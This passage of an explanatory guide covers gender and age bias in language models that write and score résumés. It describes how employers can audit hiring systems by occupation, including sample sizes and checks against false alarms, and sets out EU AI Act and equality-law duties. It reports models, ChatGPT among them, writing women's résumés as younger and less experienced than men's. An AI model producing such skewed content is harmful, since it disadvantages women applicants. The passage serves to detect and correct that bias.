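A model can also treat men and women differently according to age. In a 2025 *Nature* study, ChatGPT wrote résumés for hypothetical women that made them younger and less experienced than men, even when it started with the same information about both (Stanford University, 2025). Older men received higher ratings.

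Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes an experiment by the same researchers on how such beliefs might form in people. Participants uploaded online pictures of workers in particular occupations and estimated the average age in each occupation. Those who uploaded pictures of women gave estimates about two years lower than a control group's, while those who uploaded pictures of men gave estimates more than half a year higher. The experiment shows that online pictures can change people's estimates, but not how ChatGPT's estimates arose.

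For an employer, the missing experience is harder to deal with than a feminine tone, because a scoring program is supposed to reward experience. If a language model writes nine years of experience into Anna's résumé and eleven into Paul's, a program that requires ten will reject Anna without using her gender, so deleting her name would make no difference. An applicant can prevent this by supplying real dates and checking the result. An auditor should test older and younger candidates of each gender separately, because an average over all women can hide a disadvantage for older women.

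### Auditing by occupation

An audit should use the employer's complete system, including the exact model version, instructions, search step and cut-off. If an embedding model selects 200 résumés and a language model scores them, testing only the language model will miss anyone the search excluded. The auditor can record who passes each step to find where a gap between women and men first appears.

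The résumés should come from the occupations the employer hires for, and results should be reported separately for each. They should cover a range of qualifications and include many borderline cases. If every candidate is outstanding, all will pass and the audit will find nothing. Real résumés are preferable to generated ones, which may already contain the stereotypes the audit is meant to measure.

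The auditor then makes several versions of each résumé. One has no name or stated gender, others have male or female names, and others state the gender directly. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), an earlier audit of GPT-3.5, is a useful example. It used 32 names, four for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, plus two anonymous options. Using several names per group prevents one unusual name from determining the result, and the anonymous version shows whether the model raises one gender's score or lowers the other's. Testing names and stated gender separately would reveal cases where the two give different results, as they do with GPT 5.4.

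To test the wording, the auditor needs another set of documents. If applicants are likely to use language models, the auditor can give a model the same facts about a man and a woman, have it write both résumés, and delete the direct references to gender before scoring them. Any consistent difference in scores must then come from the content. The auditor should also read some of the pairs, because the scores don't show whether the model dropped an achievement or only changed an adjective.

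An audit's main result should be the share of each group that passes the employer's real cut-off, because that decision is what affects applicants. Average scores are useful for diagnosis. If the system fills a fixed number of places, each test pool should contain only one version of any résumé, because otherwise the male and female versions compete with each other. If the system compares candidates directly, the auditor should also vary their order.

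Detecting a gap of a few percentage points takes a lot of data. With pass rates near 50%, an audit comparing separate groups would need about 1,700 men and 1,700 women for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4.8 points at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing male and female versions of the same résumé takes far less data, because both versions list the same qualifications. If changing the gender alters the decision for 10% of résumés, about 340 pairs are enough to detect the same gap. Each occupation needs that many pairs, so an employer with many occupations may have to start with the largest ones and those in which one gender is rare.

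Testing many occupations also produces false alarms. Among 20 occupations without any bias, a test at the 5% significance level will flag one on average. The auditor can retest the flagged occupations with new résumés before drawing conclusions. An audit is at least as likely to miss real bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) argues that studies of résumé scoring tend to test a single condition and rarely check that their method could detect bias at all.

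An audit can test whether its analysis would detect a small gap by subtracting, say, 2.7% from every woman's score in a copy of the results. If the analysis misses the change, a finding of "no significant gap" means only that the audit was too small. Instructing the model to favour women is a less demanding check, since the effect in the *PNAS* study was over 20%, and an analysis could detect that but still miss a gap of ordinary size.

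Paired tests miss differences between real men and women, so the employer should also compare the pass rates of suitable men and women among its actual applicants. This requires a reliable judgement of who was suitable, ideally from people who assess a random sample without seeing the model's scores. The sample should include some rejected applicants, or the employer won't find the suitable ones the system missed.

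If the audit finds a gap, adding "ignore gender" to the prompt is easy to try but unlikely to be enough. A structured form that collects the same facts from every applicant would reduce the influence of wording, though the scores might still depend on gender. Removing names would help where the names themselves affect the scores. The employer can correct the vectors only if the system allows it, and would need to repeat the test afterwards. The employer can also stop using the score for the affected occupation while it looks for a remedy, which may be the best choice if nothing else works.

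Every change of model, prompt, cut-off or document collection calls for another audit. Models change quickly. When Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) presented an early version of the *PNAS* study in December 2024, most of the six models in the final paper did not yet exist. An employer whose supplier updates the model automatically should ask for notice, keep a fixed set of test résumés to compare versions, and add new résumés in case the old set has ended up in a model's training data.

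### Duties under European law

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, including software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The supplier must manage the system's risks, examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must assign competent people to that oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system makes or assists decisions about them.

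The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with a start date of August 2, 2026 for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems of this kind until December 2, 2027 at the latest. Employers should check the start date in the current consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal site, rather than in older guidance.

Waiting for that date would be a mistake because EU equality law already prohibits sex discrimination in recruitment. The prohibition covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. A program that marks down wording more common among women could count as indirect discrimination even if it never receives an applicant's gender. Telling the model to favour women could also create a legal problem by disadvantaging men. The law firm Garrigues,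 in *The use of AI in people management requires new guarantees*, recommends auditing the systems, keeping them under human supervision and training the staff who use them.

The AI Act sets no numerical limit on the gap between men's and women's pass rates, so the auditor has to justify the choice of measure. Carrasco Farré argues that audits under the Act should examine each occupation separately, because an audit based on averages would approve a system like those in the *PNAS* study. Good records make such audits possible and also matter in disputes. More than 15,000 job seekers have joined an American age-discrimination case against the software company Workday, according to Bot Mutiny, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. An employer that stores each score with the model version, the cut-off and the final decision can show which of its own applicants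 the AI scored.
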